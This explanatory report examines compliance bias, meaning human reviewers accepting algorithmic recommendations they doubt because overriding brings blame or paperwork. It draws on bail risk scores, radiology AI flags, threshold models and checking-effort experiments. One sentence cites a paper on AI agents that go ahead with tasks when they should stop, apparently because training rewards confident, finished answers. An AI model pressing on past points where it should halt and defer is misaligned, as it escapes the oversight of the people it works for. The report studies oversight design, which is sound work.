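# How compliance bias weakens human oversight of algorithms

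## What is a human reviewer supposed to add to an algorithm, and what is compliance bias?

Many institutions now split decisions between an algorithm and a person. The algorithm turns data about a case into a recommendation, such as whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial or whether a brain scan shows a bleed. A human reviewer then accepts or rejects the recommendation. An override is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation. This arrangement relies on reviewers to catch the algorithm's mistakes. They may not do so when overriding has drawbacks for them, such as blame or extra paperwork, because they then have a private reason to accept recommendations that look wrong. Compliance bias is the resulting tendency to accept such recommendations.

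A detention hearing in New Jersey in August 2017 shows what a human reviewer can contribute. The hearing was later the subject of the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018). Judges in the state receive a Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses nine factors, including age and prior convictions, to rate a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime. Mercedes, who faced drug charges, scored 5 out of 6 for missing court and 6 out of 6 for new crime, and the recommendation was against release. Part of the score came from a "pending charge" in an earlier shooting case. The judge noticed that Mercedes had not been out on release in the shooting case when he was arrested on the drug charges. The judge said the recommendation would have been to release Mercedes if the pending charge had not been counted, and he ordered release with monitoring.

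The State appealed. The higher court agreed that the judge had corrected a mistake in the assessment, but found that he had made others. He had treated two drug convictions as one, apparently given little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted evidence because of doubts about an informant, which should have waited until a later stage of the case. The court sent the matter back for him to reconsider. An override can therefore correct one error and introduce others. The court also did not decide whether the recommendation was wrong. A score with a bad input can still lead to the better decision.

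The judge's information about the arrest, which the tool lacked, is an example of private information. A more ordinary example, from McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, is a judge who learns something from a defendant's answers in court. In another New Jersey case, the state's Appellate Division considered how a juvenile record should affect detention, given that the risk scores do not reflect it.

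### The four outcomes of a review

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a hypothetical reviewer who sees 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right (900)** | Right decision stands: 870 | Right recommendation spoiled: 30 |
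| **Recommendation wrong (100)** | Error passes: 50 | Error corrected: 50 |

The override rate is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 80 in 1,000, or 8%. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 50%. Override precision is the share of overrides that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision, here 50 in 80, or about 63%. Error-correcting value is the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects minus the number of right ones the reviewer replaces with wrong decisions, here 50 minus 30, or 20. Accuracy therefore rises from 90% for the algorithm alone to 92% with the reviewer.

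None of the three percentages can substitute for the value. If a more cautious reviewer overrides only 15 of the same recommendations and is right about 14 of them, precision rises to 93%, but the catch rate falls to 14% and the value to 13. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and probably the least informative. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and 90% did worse, although the two groups overrode at similar rates.

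When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as is often the case, the count needs weights. Suppose all 50 corrected errors in the table were needless detentions, and all 30 spoiled recommendations led to releases that ended in a new crime. If an institution regards such a release as twice as harmful as a needless detention, the value becomes 50 minus 60, and the reviewer has made things worse despite raising accuracy.

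The catch rate is also hard to compute in practice, because someone must know which accepted recommendations were wrong. A court that detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. Institutions can get around this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real recommendations, or by using statistical methods like those Angelova and colleagues built for bail.

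The benchmark for a human reviewer is the algorithm working alone. A reviewer can easily improve on unaided human judgement by following a better algorithm every time, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then unclear why the reviewer is there, apart from legal and ethical reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "synergy" only for the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which person and system together can outperform either one alone.

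### How a less accurate person can improve a more accurate algorithm

A person who is right less often than an algorithm can still help if they are right in some cases the algorithm gets wrong. For example, an algorithm might be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person working alone in 800. If the person's 200 mistakes include all 100 of the algorithm's, the person can't correct any of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 20 cases, and the person will be right in the other 80 or so that the algorithm gets wrong. The person will also be wrong in about 180 cases that the algorithm gets right.

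Accuracy stays at 90% if the person never overrides the algorithm, and falls to the person's own 80% if they override it in all 260 disputed cases. To do better than 90%, the person needs some way to tell the 80 disputed cases where the algorithm is wrong from the 180 where it is right. Private information can provide this. Overriding 60 of the 80 and only 20 of the 180 would raise accuracy to 94%.

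Recent evidence on how far human and machine mistakes overlap is somewhat discouraging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that human and model errors were positively correlated. Instructing the models to look for factors that others might miss reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

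Byun and Wilder also worked out why the correlation matters to someone who does not know how good an AI is. In their model a person has an estimate of some true quantity and sees the AI's estimate as well. If the person knows exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate is useful. If the AI's quality is uncertain, the person can be sure of gaining from it only when

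γ < δ × (noise in the person's estimate ÷ total variance of the person's estimate).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. When they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, to compensate. This condition applies to a person trying to improve their own judgement, so it does not translate directly into a rule for overriding an algorithm. But shared errors also limit what a reviewer can add, because they leave fewer cases in which the reviewer is right and the algorithm is wrong.

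*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a combined system can outperform both the person and the algorithm, even when the two do worse on the same kinds of cases.

A reviewer must also know when to press a disagreement, which is harder. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines parties whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will, in some settings, do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. This is because a person can be calibrated across all their cases but not across the disputed ones. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure in each of 1,000 cases and right in 950. The algorithm disagrees in 60 cases, including 40 of the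 50 the reviewer got wrong. The reviewer is then right in only a third of the disputed cases.

The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that gains are rare. It leaves two ways to avoid that case. One party can decide by default while the other overrides it only when certain of an obvious mistake. Or someone can collect data on how the two parties' judgements and the actual outcomes vary together, and learn from it where each party is more accurate. Most reviewers have no such data, and when they doubt the algorithm, they are probably rarely certain that it is wrong.

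Some judges still outperform the algorithm. In a survey that Angelova and colleagues ran among the judges they studied, those who did so put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail. The others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists the algorithm's inputs as including prior arrests and convictions, parole or probation status, and age at first arrest. Both groups had information beyond these inputs, but only the judges who outperformed the algorithm used it well. Angelova and colleagues regard this part of their evidence as suggestive.

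### What compliance bias is

A reviewer with good private information adds nothing if she keeps it to herself. Compliance bias is a tendency to follow a recommendation because departing from it would leave the reviewer worse off than following it, whatever the merits of the case. McLaughlin and Spiess study the same thing under the name "recommendation-dependent preferences", meaning that the recommendation changes what the decision-maker wants to do as well as what she believes. In their account, the institution loses because the final decision reflects less of what she knows.

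The term "compliance bias" has no settled meaning. This report uses it for a bias in the person reviewing an algorithm, which is unrelated to corporate compliance with regulations. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses it for AI agents' tendency to go ahead with a task when they should stop, which it attributes to training that rewards confident, finished answers.

Compliance bias is easy to confuse with other reasons for accepting a recommendation. Suppose software flags a brain scan as showing a bleed, and the radiologist accepts the flag and orders further tests. She could have done this for any of three reasons, and the hospital's records would look the same for each. She may have found the scan ambiguous and known that the software is right more often than she is on such scans. This is justified reliance, even if the flag turns out to be false. Or she may have assumed the software was right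 and skipped the close look that would have revealed a harmless artefact. This is automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output because of misplaced belief in it or reduced checking. Or she may have shown compliance bias by looking closely and judging that the patient would be better off without more tests, but ordering them anyway because she would be in serious trouble if she dismissed the flag and there was a bleed.

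The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and still defer to the machine. The strong form is most like compliance bias, because in both the reviewer has seen the reason to override. But someone with strong automation bias thinks the machine knows better, while someone with compliance bias thinks the machine is probably wrong and goes along with it anyway. Removing the drawbacks of overriding should therefore change the decision of someone with compliance bias but not of someone with strong automation bias. In practice one person can have both tendencies, which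 makes the result of this test harder to interpret.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a tendency to discount or override algorithmic advice after seeing the system err, even when the system outperforms human judgement. An averse radiologist would dismiss flags that she should accept. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias, since it produces too little compliance rather than too much. Making overrides more burdensome can keep an averse reviewer from rejecting good recommendations, so a fall in the override rate does not by itself indicate harm.

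Compliance bias also differs from a lack of authority or skill. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with compliance bias may have the power and the knowledge. Her intentions seem to be the main problem, because protecting herself and correcting the algorithm's error call for different decisions.

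### What an override can cost

The burdens of overriding an algorithm include blame if things go wrong, an audit, having to give written reasons, needing a second person's sign-off, and delay. The analysis depends mainly on when the reviewer faces each burden.

Reviewers are usually blamed for an override only when it proves mistaken. McLaughlin and Spiess build their model on this kind of penalty. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain suffers an extra loss only if the defendant then commits a crime. They expect such penalties to be lopsided, because a judge who wrongly jails someone against a recommendation to release may face no scrutiny, since nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released.

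Experiments with mock jurors suggest how large the penalty could be in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged hypothetical malpractice suits against radiologists. In one scenario, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient over 56% of the time when the description did not mention AI, half of the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026) describes a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag after a single reading had failed in the duty of care,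 compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, described the incentive to defer: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird added that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up. The experiments measure how laypeople assign fault in invented cases, not how much radiologists change their readings in response.

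Written reasons work differently, because the reviewer must give them for every override, including the correct ones. New Jersey's revised statutes (2021) require a court to explain in its release order any departure from the risk assessment's recommendation. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent a case back for a written explanation because the trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving one. Written reasons can help a higher court understand a decision. In the Mercedes case, the same court complained that it could not follow the trial judge's doubts about the identification because he had not put them on the record. But having to write reasons is still a burden on the reviewer whether the override is right or wrong, and so are a mandatory sign-off and the wait for a colleague to give it. An audit is the same kind of burden if every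 override triggers it, but not if only those that end badly do.

As reviewers grow more confident that the algorithm is wrong, the penalty they expect for a mistaken override shrinks, but the extra work of overriding stays the same. A judge who is certain that a score is based on a miscounted charge has little reason to fear blame for ignoring it, but still has to write the explanation.

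## How does a cost on overriding change which recommendations get overridden?

A cost on overriding raises the reviewer's override threshold, which is how likely a recommendation must seem to be wrong before the reviewer overrides it. The reviewer first stops making the overrides they are least sure about. The remaining overrides are mostly correct, so the damage is hard to see in an institution's records.

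### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a reviewer faces a yes-or-no decision, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Let q be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong, and let every wrong decision cost the reviewer 1. Accepting the recommendation has an expected cost of q. Overriding it has an expected cost of 1 − q, because the override is a mistake if the recommendation is right. A reviewer who minimizes expected cost therefore overrides when q is above 0.5.

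Now suppose that a mistaken override also brings a penalty D, such as blame. The expected cost of overriding rises to (1 − q)(1 + D), and the reviewer overrides only if

q > (1 + D) ÷ (2 + D).

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when the penalty is as bad for the reviewer as the wrong decision (D = 1), and to 0.9 when the penalty is eight times as bad (D = 8). It never reaches 1, because a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong expects no penalty.

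With a flat cost k for every override, such as a written explanation, the expected cost of overriding is (1 − q) + k, and the reviewer overrides only if

q > (1 + k) ÷ 2.

At k = 0.5, the reviewer overrides a recommendation only if she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. At k = 1 or more, she accepts even a recommendation she knows is wrong.

A flat cost and a penalty for mistakes set the same threshold when k = D ÷ (2 + D). A penalty of 8 therefore has the same effect as a flat cost of 0.8, and even an enormous penalty has less effect than a flat cost of 1. An institution that worries about blame but regards paperwork as harmless may be wrong about which has more effect, depending on how heavy the paperwork is.

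Both costs are measured relative to how much the reviewer minds a wrong decision, which may be much less than she should. Twenty minutes of form-filling is trivial compared with a needless week in jail, but a judge may not weigh them that way because the defendant is the one jailed. If she minds the wrong decision only a quarter as much as she should, a burden that ought to count as 0.25 counts as 1 and stops every override. A flat cost of 1 is therefore more plausible than it sounds.

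Some reviewers face both kinds of cost, which makes their threshold (1 + D + k) ÷ (2 + D). A New Jersey judge who puts the blame at D = 1 and the written explanation at k = 0.5 needs to be more than 83% sure a recommendation is wrong before overriding it.

Compliance bias comes from the difference between the penalties for wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting a recommendation. If wrongly accepting carried a penalty E, the threshold for a reviewer facing only penalties would be (1 + D) ÷ (2 + D + E). This returns to 0.5 when E equals D, so raising both penalties equally does not produce compliance bias. But the mock-juror experiment on brain scans suggests that E is, if anything, below zero for a radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also missed.

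### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer is calibrated, so her q matches the share of errors in each row. The last column shows the net reduction in errors if she overrode every case in the row.

| Reviewer's q | Cases | Wrong recommendations | Net gain from overriding all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 850 | 17 | −816 |
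| 0.3 | 60 | 18 | −24 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | +10 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 | +15 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 15 | +15 |

A reviewer who faces no penalty overrides the recommendations in the bottom three rows. The next table shows how this changes as the penalty for a mistaken override grows.

| Penalty D | Threshold | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Error-correcting value | Override precision | Catch rate |
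|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 90 | 65 | 25 | 40 | 72% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 87.5% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 15% |

Flat costs of one-third and 0.8 would give the same results as penalties of 1 and 8. A flat cost of 1 would also remove the last 15 overrides.

When the penalty rises from D = 0 to D = 8, the share of overrides that are mistaken falls from more than a quarter to zero, but the number of the algorithm's errors that pass rises from 35 to 85. A supervisor who audits only the overrides will think the penalty is working, because those errors are all in recommendations that the reviewer accepted. The override rate also falls from 9% to 1.5%, which might look like evidence that the algorithm has improved.

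The high precision is almost no evidence of the reviewer's skill, because it mostly reflects how high her threshold is. If a calibrated reviewer overrides only when q is above 0.9, at least 90% of her overrides will be right on average, however good or bad she is at finding errors.

Even at D = 8, the reviewer reduces errors from 100 to 85. The penalty prevents much of the improvement she could make, but the overrides she still makes reduce errors on average. Her contribution falls to zero only when she stops overriding altogether.

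### Why a small cost forfeits little and a large one forfeits much

Overriding a recommendation that is wrong with probability q prevents 2q − 1 errors on average, because it corrects an error with probability q and creates one with probability 1 − q. This average is zero at q = 0.5. A small cost on overriding removes only the overrides with q close to 0.5, so it adds very few errors.

Larger penalties remove more valuable overrides. In the example, raising the penalty D from 0 to 1 removes 50 overrides and loses 10 net corrections, or 0.2 per override. Raising it from 1 to 8 removes only 25 more overrides but loses 15 net corrections, or 0.6 per override. The 15 overrides that remain are worth a full correction each. A penalty below 0.5 would change nothing, because the reviewer has no cases with q between 0.5 and 0.6.

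The pattern is neater if the reviewer's doubtful cases lie evenly between q = 0.5 and q = 1. A flat cost of k then removes a share k of the overrides and a share k² of their value:

| Cost of overriding | Overrides lost | Error-correcting value lost |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| D = 1 (same as k = 0.33) | 33% | 11% |
| D = 8 (same as k = 0.8) | 80% | 64% |
| k = 1 | 100% | 100% |

This would suggest that requiring a one-line note of reasons does almost no harm. But the argument works only if the reviewer's threshold for overriding was roughly right before anyone added the cost. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) illustrates what can happen otherwise, through an experiment that put a cost on following the algorithm instead. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. Some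 of them knew that a personnel specialist, whose ratings affected who would get more work, would see how often they switched. These workers apparently feared that switching would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

Almog's model of this situation is also a threshold rule. Workers should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own answer falls below a cut-off set by the AI's accuracy. A penalty for switching lowers the cut-off workers use, a reward raises it, and both reduce accuracy. In the experiment, workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched on 26.2% of images and were 76.4% accurate, while the others switched on 30.5% and were 79.1% accurate.

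That is a loss of roughly 0.6 correct answers for every switch they gave up, far more than we would expect if those switches had been about as likely to hurt as to help. The likely reason is that the workers were already too reluctant to switch. The AI was right 85% of the time, so even the workers whose reliance was private would have done better by always taking its answer. The visible group started with too high a threshold for switching and raised it further, so even a small increase would have reduced their accuracy. By the same reasoning, a modest cost on overriding the AI might have helped them.

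### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

The thresholds above are a special case of McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendation-dependent preferences. It is a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ somewhat from its own. Here the principal is the institution that designs the algorithm, and the agent is the judge or doctor who decides.

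The institution first chooses a rule for turning the algorithm's information into one of two recommendations, "safe" or "risky". In a bail case, the safe action is to detain the defendant and the risky one is to release them. The judge then sees the facts available to everyone, her own private signal, and the recommendation, but not the algorithm's signal. She makes her decision, and the outcome turns out good or bad. The institution and the judge both know in advance how the signals and outcomes vary together.

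The institution loses c₁ when the judge detains someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ when she releases someone who misses court or commits a crime. The judge minds these losses as much as the institution does, but she also has two of her own. She loses an extra Δ₂ if she releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and the defendant misses court or commits a crime. She loses an extra Δ₁ if she detains a defendant against a recommendation to release and the defendant would have behaved well.

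Without the extra losses, the judge releases a defendant whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at or below c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂). With them, she uses a different limit for each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Judge releases if the probability of a bad outcome is at most |
|---|---|
| Detain | c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) |
| Release | (c₁ + Δ₁) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) |

Setting c₁ and c₂ to 1 and both extra losses to D gives the earlier formula. The general version is more useful when one mistake is much worse than the other, as in medicine. Suppose missing a brain bleed is ten times as harmful as ordering a needless test. A doctor with no fear of blame would skip the test when the chance of a bleed was below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If software has recommended the test, and missing a bleed after overriding it would feel twice as bad to her (Δ₂ = 10), she skips the test only when the chance is below 1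 in 21, or about 5%. Patients whose chance of a bleed is between about 5% and 9% therefore get a test that she thinks they would be better off without.

The information in a recommendation still helps the judge estimate risk, but the shift in the judge's threshold is unhelpful, at least from the institution's point of view. Bail decisions provide some field evidence for this kind of effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with a change in the cost of certain decisions.

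McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so it can arise without a supervisor or a court. If the judge compares her results with what would have happened had she followed the recommendation, and feels losses λ times as strongly as gains, she acts as though the extra loss, D, were λ − 1 times the ordinary one. A judge who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would act as though D were 1, and would want to be 67% sure before overriding even if nobody punished her for overriding.

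McLaughlin and Spiess include flat costs in their paper as an extension. They find it less realistic that someone would knowingly accept an error, but they point out that a flat cost describes institutions that penalize every departure from a recommendation, regardless of how it turns out.

### Why more adherence means worse decisions in the model

McLaughlin and Spiess prove in Proposition 1 that, for any fixed way of giving recommendations, larger extra losses make the judge follow the recommendations at least as often. The extra losses do not change what the judge believes about any defendant, only the limit she compares that belief with. As the limit moves, some overrides become acceptances and no acceptance becomes an override. The proposition also shows that as the extra losses grow without bound, the chance of a mistaken override falls to zero, because the judge departs from the recommendation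 only when she is practically certain.

Under Proposition 2, a larger extra loss leaves the institution worse off or, at best, no better off. When the extra loss makes a judge accept a recommendation she would otherwise have overridden, she does so despite thinking, based on everything she knows, that overriding would do less harm. The institution shares her view of harm, so each such case adds to its expected loss. The damage is greatest where the evidence is weak, because a judge who could easily be wrong either way may accept the recommendation to avoid the extra loss, while one who is sure of the outcome ignores it.

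McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example. The judge's private signal and the algorithm's signal are independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its own number is above one-half, and the only extra loss is for mistaken releases.

Suppose the judge's number is 0.2 and the algorithm recommends detention. She knows that the algorithm's number is between 0.5 and 1, and that the defendant will offend only if it is at least 0.8. The chance of that is 40%. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and there is no penalty, she releases defendants whose chance of offending is below 50%, so she releases this one. A penalty of 1 lowers that limit to 33%, so she detains the defendant instead.

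Working through the whole range of signals gives the following results per 1,000 defendants:

| Extra loss for a mistaken release | Releases against advice | Mistaken releases among these | Needless detentions on the algorithm's advice | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 31 | 31 | 125 |
| 1 | 83 | 14 | 56 | 132 |
| 8 | 25 | 1 | 101 | 165 |

The last column includes about 62 errors that follow recommendations to release, which this penalty does not affect. The judge alone and the algorithm alone would each make 250 errors, and together, without a penalty, they make half as many. With a penalty of 8, the judge almost never releases someone who offends after she has ignored advice to detain them, but she needlessly detains more than three times as many people as she would without one. A court that tracked only crimes by released defendants would miss these extra detentions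 and consider the penalty a success.

When one kind of error has worse consequences than another, people seem to make fewer of the first and more of the second. In 2006, tennis began letting players challenge officials' line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. Officials make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's verdict, so it cannot inform them about where the ball landed. But reversing a wrong "out" call is more awkward than reversing a wrong "in" call, because the rally has already stopped and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared calls on balls within 20 mm of the line with and without this review. With it, mistaken "in" calls were 8.6 percentage points more common and mistaken "out" calls 4.1 points less common. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye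 at random, and the estimates are less precise when the comparison covers only events observed both with and without review, but the shift is in the direction we would expect if officials were avoiding the more awkward reversal.

### When a recommendation is worse than none

More surprisingly, Proposition 2 also shows that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than if the judge had never received one. This cannot happen when she understands the recommendation and can override it at no cost, because she can then always disregard it.

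For example, suppose that a judge working alone is right in 90% of cases and a weak algorithm in 60%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that the two possible answers are equally likely to be right beforehand. When the judge and the algorithm disagree, the judge is right six times out of seven, so her q is about 0.86. As long as D is below 5, she overrides every recommendation she disagrees with, and 90% of decisions are right. At D = 5 the threshold reaches her q and she stops overriding. Accuracy then drops to the algorithm's 60%, although the judge knows as much as before.

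McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings where the algorithm must always recommend one of two actions, the designer cannot avoid this by choosing a better rule for which one to recommend. They then study algorithms that sometimes make no recommendation.

If the recommendation is the best decision on the algorithm's own information, a calibrated judge who shares the institution's aims never does worse than the algorithm alone, however large the penalty for overriding, because the overrides she still makes are good ones. A recommendation can therefore make decisions worse only where the judge alone would have beaten the algorithm. In the uniform example, the judge and the algorithm are equally good alone, so she never does worse with the recommendation than without it. The danger is greatest when an expert uses a weak algorithm, or when a good algorithm is applied to cases unlike those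 it was built for.

### What the model assumes about the reviewer

The conclusion that a cost on overriding can only do harm depends on the reviewer being calibrated, and real reviewers may not be. Almog and colleagues cite research showing that miscalibrated beliefs can make people rely too much or too little on algorithmic advice.

In the 1,000-case example, a penalty on overriding can help if the reviewer is overconfident. Suppose that the 50 recommendations she considers 60% likely to be wrong are wrong only 30% of the time, and that the other 15 errors she expected there are among the 850 cases she considered safe. With no penalty she still makes 90 overrides, but they now correct 50 errors and create 40, for a value of 10. A penalty of 1 stops her from overriding the 50 cases she misjudged, which raises the value to 30. A penalty of 8 is too large and raises the value only to 15. The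 best size for the penalty depends on how overconfident she is.

An underconfident reviewer, by contrast, already accepts recommendations that she has good reason to reject, and any cost on overriding makes her accept more of them.

The model also assumes that, apart from the extra losses, the reviewer and the institution want the same thing. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the two weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. Suppose an institution considers a needless detention and a bad release equally harmful, but a judge assigns a loss of 1 to the first and 3 to the second. She releases only defendants whose risk is 25% or lower, while the institution's limit is 50%. If a needless detention against a recommendation to release carried an extra loss of 2, her limit for defendants recommended for release would rise to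 50%. If a bad release against a recommendation to detain carried the same extra loss, her limit for defendants recommended for detention would fall to about 17%, making her even more cautious than the institution wants. McLaughlin and Spiess expect penalties to fall mainly on bad releases, so an overly cautious judge is more likely to face the penalty that makes her decisions worse.

Reviewers must also understand what a recommendation means. The model assumes they know how often each recommendation goes with each outcome, which is a lot to expect of a busy judge. If a tool recommends detention whenever the risk is above 20%, a judge who takes "detain" to mean that the defendant will probably offend starts with a q that is far too low. She can then do worse with the recommendation than without it, even without a penalty for overriding, and a penalty adds to the error.

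Finally, the model takes the reviewer's private information as given. In practice she has to look for that information, and she has less reason to look if she expects to accept the recommendation anyway.

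## Why would a reviewer who expects to comply stop looking for errors?

Looking for errors takes effort, which is worthwhile only if what the reviewer finds might change her decision. A radiologist who doubts a flagged bleed could spend ten minutes comparing the scan with the patient's older ones. If she would order more tests whatever the older scans showed, those ten minutes would achieve nothing. A penalty for overriding therefore leads reviewers to accept recommendations they think are wrong, and also gives them less reason to find out which ones are wrong.

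### When checking is worth the effort

The simplest case is a check that always settles whether the recommendation is right. Suppose a wrong decision costs the reviewer 1, a check costs her C, and every override carries a flat cost of k. Before she checks, the recommendation has a probability q of being wrong, which is low enough that she would accept it unchecked. A check reveals an error with probability q, and correcting the error saves her 1 − k. She therefore checks only if

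q × (1 − k) > C.

If 10% of recommendations are wrong and checking one reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.02, she checks as long as k is below 0.8. A penalty for mistaken overrides doesn't change this, because a reviewer who has checked never overrides a correct recommendation.

When a check leaves some doubt, as most do, the penalty also matters. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the reviewer could sort recommendations into groups whose chance of being wrong ranged from 2% to 100%. Suppose sorting now reduces her payoff by 0.02 per case. If she skips it, every recommendation looks 10% likely to be wrong, and she accepts them all.

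The reviewer's own gain from checking is the number of wrong decisions she avoids, minus the penalties she expects to incur. With no penalty, she avoids a net 40 errors in 1,000 cases, or 0.04 per case. With a penalty of 1, her overrides correct 35 errors and create 5, a net reduction of 30. The five penalties reduce her own gain to 25, or 0.025 per case. With a penalty of 8, she overrides only the 15 recommendations she is certain about, for a gain of 0.015 per case.

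| Penalty D | Her gain per case before effort | Her gain after paying 0.02 to check | Error-correcting value if checking is free | Error-correcting value if checking costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 15 | 0 |

At D = 8 she stops checking. The 15 errors that she would have recognized with certainty now pass along with the other 85.

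### How a gradual rise in cost can end oversight suddenly

In this example, the reviewer stops checking and corrects no errors once the penalty reaches 2. Just below that point, she still corrects 35 errors and creates 5. If checking took no effort, raising the penalty from 1.9 to 2.1 would not change any of her decisions, because her override threshold would rise only from 74% to 76% and she has no cases in between. When the effort of checking is valued at 0.02, the same increase reduces her error-correcting value from 30 to 0.

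The institution would still want her to check at that point, because avoiding 30 errors is worth more than the effort, which is valued at 20. But she also expects a penalty of 2 for each of five mistaken overrides, and that total of 10 cancels the net benefit of checking.

Flat costs discourage checking more than penalties do. A flat cost of one-third sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1, but when checking costs 0.02, the reviewer facing the penalty keeps checking, while the one facing the flat cost stops because checking gains her only about 0.017 per case. Even a flat cost of 0.25 is enough to stop her. The flat cost applies even to the overrides she is certain about, which provide much of her reward for checking. Paperwork may therefore do more damage than its effect on the threshold suggests.

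The collapse is less abrupt if a reviewer can check a little instead of choosing between a full check and none. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI's draft for an error and decides how long to look. Checking pays only if the draft's chance of containing an error is above

κ ÷ (c − R),

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the cost of an error that slips through, and R is the cost of repairing one, all in minutes. Lijo does not study costs on overriding, but paperwork after each correction would add to R. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, κ is 5, and c is 120:

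| Cost of each correction (R) | Time spent checking a draft | Share of drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4.5% |
| 30 minutes (20 of paperwork) | 2.9 minutes | 5.6% |
| 70 minutes (60 of paperwork) | 0 | 10% |

Here, checking declines steadily until it stops. Checking might also decline steadily across an institution with many reviewers even if each one stops abruptly, because reviewers differ in workload and in how much they fear blame, and so stop at different times.

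Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model, acting as the reviewer, checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. Its prompt stated the costs and the drafter's error rate. As the stated rate rose, the reviewer switched from checking almost nothing to checking everything, close to the point where the costs broke even. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model that was given explicit costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

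### Rational inattention

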